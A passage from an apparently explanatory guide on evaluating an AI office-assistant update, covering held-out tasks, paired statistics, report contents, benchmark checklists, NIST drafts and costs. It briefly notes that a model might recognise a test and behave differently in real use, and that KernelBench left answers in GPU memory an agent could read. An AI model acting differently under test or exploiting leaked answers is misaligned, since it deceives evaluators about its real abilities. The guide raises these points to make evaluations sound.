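Stopping for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as running out of budget, doesn't raise the false-positive rate. Re-estimating W partway through and adjusting the number of tasks also does little harm, as long as the person doing it can't see which version is ahead.

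The developers should read the failures after the test, but any task they read becomes part of the development set, and replacing all 200 would cost $10,000. The team can save some of that money by opening only the tasks on familiar applications. The other 100 remain unread, but the company has already used their scores once, and the team should note this in the next report.

### What the report contains

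A reader should be able to check the team's conclusion without asking it for anything. The report therefore includes:

- the claim, the nine-point target, and the dated plan with any departures from it;
- who wrote the tasks, which applications they cover, and what the developers had seen;
- the number of tasks, applications and runs, which gives readers the real sample size;
- both scores, the paired difference, its interval, and the correlation between the versions' results;
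- the scores of the idle agent and the agent without tools;
- the grading errors that readers found in each version, and how often the readers agreed;
- the number of prompts and settings the developers tried, and the number of times anyone has scored a system on the held-out set;
- the exact model versions, provider, settings and harness code.

Miller recommends reporting the correlation so that readers can calculate the standard error of a paired difference from the two separate standard errors. The International Network also asks evaluators to keep full logs of both the agent and the judge, with labels that distinguish final runs from debugging, and to report any signs that the model identified the task as a possible test, since it might behave differently in real use.

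### The checklist and official guidance

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, has three parts. The first covers task validity, which means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested. Its ten items include stating tool versions, handling service interruptions, clearing leftover data between tasks, hiding the answers from the agent, and providing a program that solves each task. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the grader's verdict is right, for example that it accepts every correct end state. The third covers reporting.

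Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. KernelBench, for example, left correct answers in GPU memory, where an agent could read them. Using the checklist on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. However, the checklist gives one point for each item, so a flaw that ruins a benchmark can lower its score no more than a minor one does. Its items on tasks and grading also don't address how many tasks a test needs.

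In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced draft guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft focuses more on the process of evaluation, with sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It covers both language models and agents. NIST called the practices preliminary and asked readers which were already established.

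The International Network's document builds on that draft. It recommends power analysis, repeated runs and checking judges against people, and the office team does all three. The document formally excludes tests of agents and tests that evaluators build themselves. The office test is both, so it falls outside the document's scope, though the document notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

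A related NIST publication on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy". This distinction corresponds to the one between L and θ. NIST estimates generalized accuracy with a regression model that includes each question's difficulty, and reports that this measures uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. It tested the approach on 22 models and three question-answering benchmarks, so the advantage has yet to be shown for tool-use tests. In August NIST released a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

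### Where the money goes

The office test costs about $16,800, plus a few days of staff time for the plan, the software and the report:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing and checking 200 held-out tasks | $10,000 |
| One run of each task by both versions | $800 |
| Four more runs of each task by both versions | $3,200 |
| Two people reading 100 transcripts | $2,000 |
| Runs on the development set, including those to estimate B and W | $400 |
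| Baseline without tools | $400 |
| Idle agent | almost nothing |

Many of the most useful precautions are cheap. Running the idle agent, fixing the analysis in advance, pairing the results and recording the software versions take hours of work rather than thousands of dollars. New tasks are by far the largest expense, followed by repeated runs and human reading.

### What a team with 50 tasks can claim

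A team that can't afford new tasks can still buy runs. The table shows the smallest gain that a comparison on 50 tasks detects with 80% power, using the same B, W and correlation of 0.5, and ignoring any shared applications:

| Runs per version | On these 50 tasks | On other tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 points | 23 points |
| 5 | 8 points | 16 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 14 points |

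With 20 runs, which cost $4,000 for both versions, the team can say with some confidence whether an update made the assistant better or worse by four points or more on the team's own list. This is useful if the list contains the requests the company cares about most. For other requests, the team can claim only large gains, and only if the developers haven't tuned the assistant on the 50 tasks.

The team should also avoid applying the International Network's percentages to such a small set. A 30% share would leave 15 tasks for the final evaluation, and even with five runs per version, the team could reliably detect only gains of at least about 28 points. Keeping ten tasks for development and holding out 40 would lower that minimum to about 17 points.

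Fifty tasks can also reveal a serious failure, such as deleting the wrong file, but they can't rule one out. If none occurs in one run of each task, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, the upper end of the exact 95% interval.
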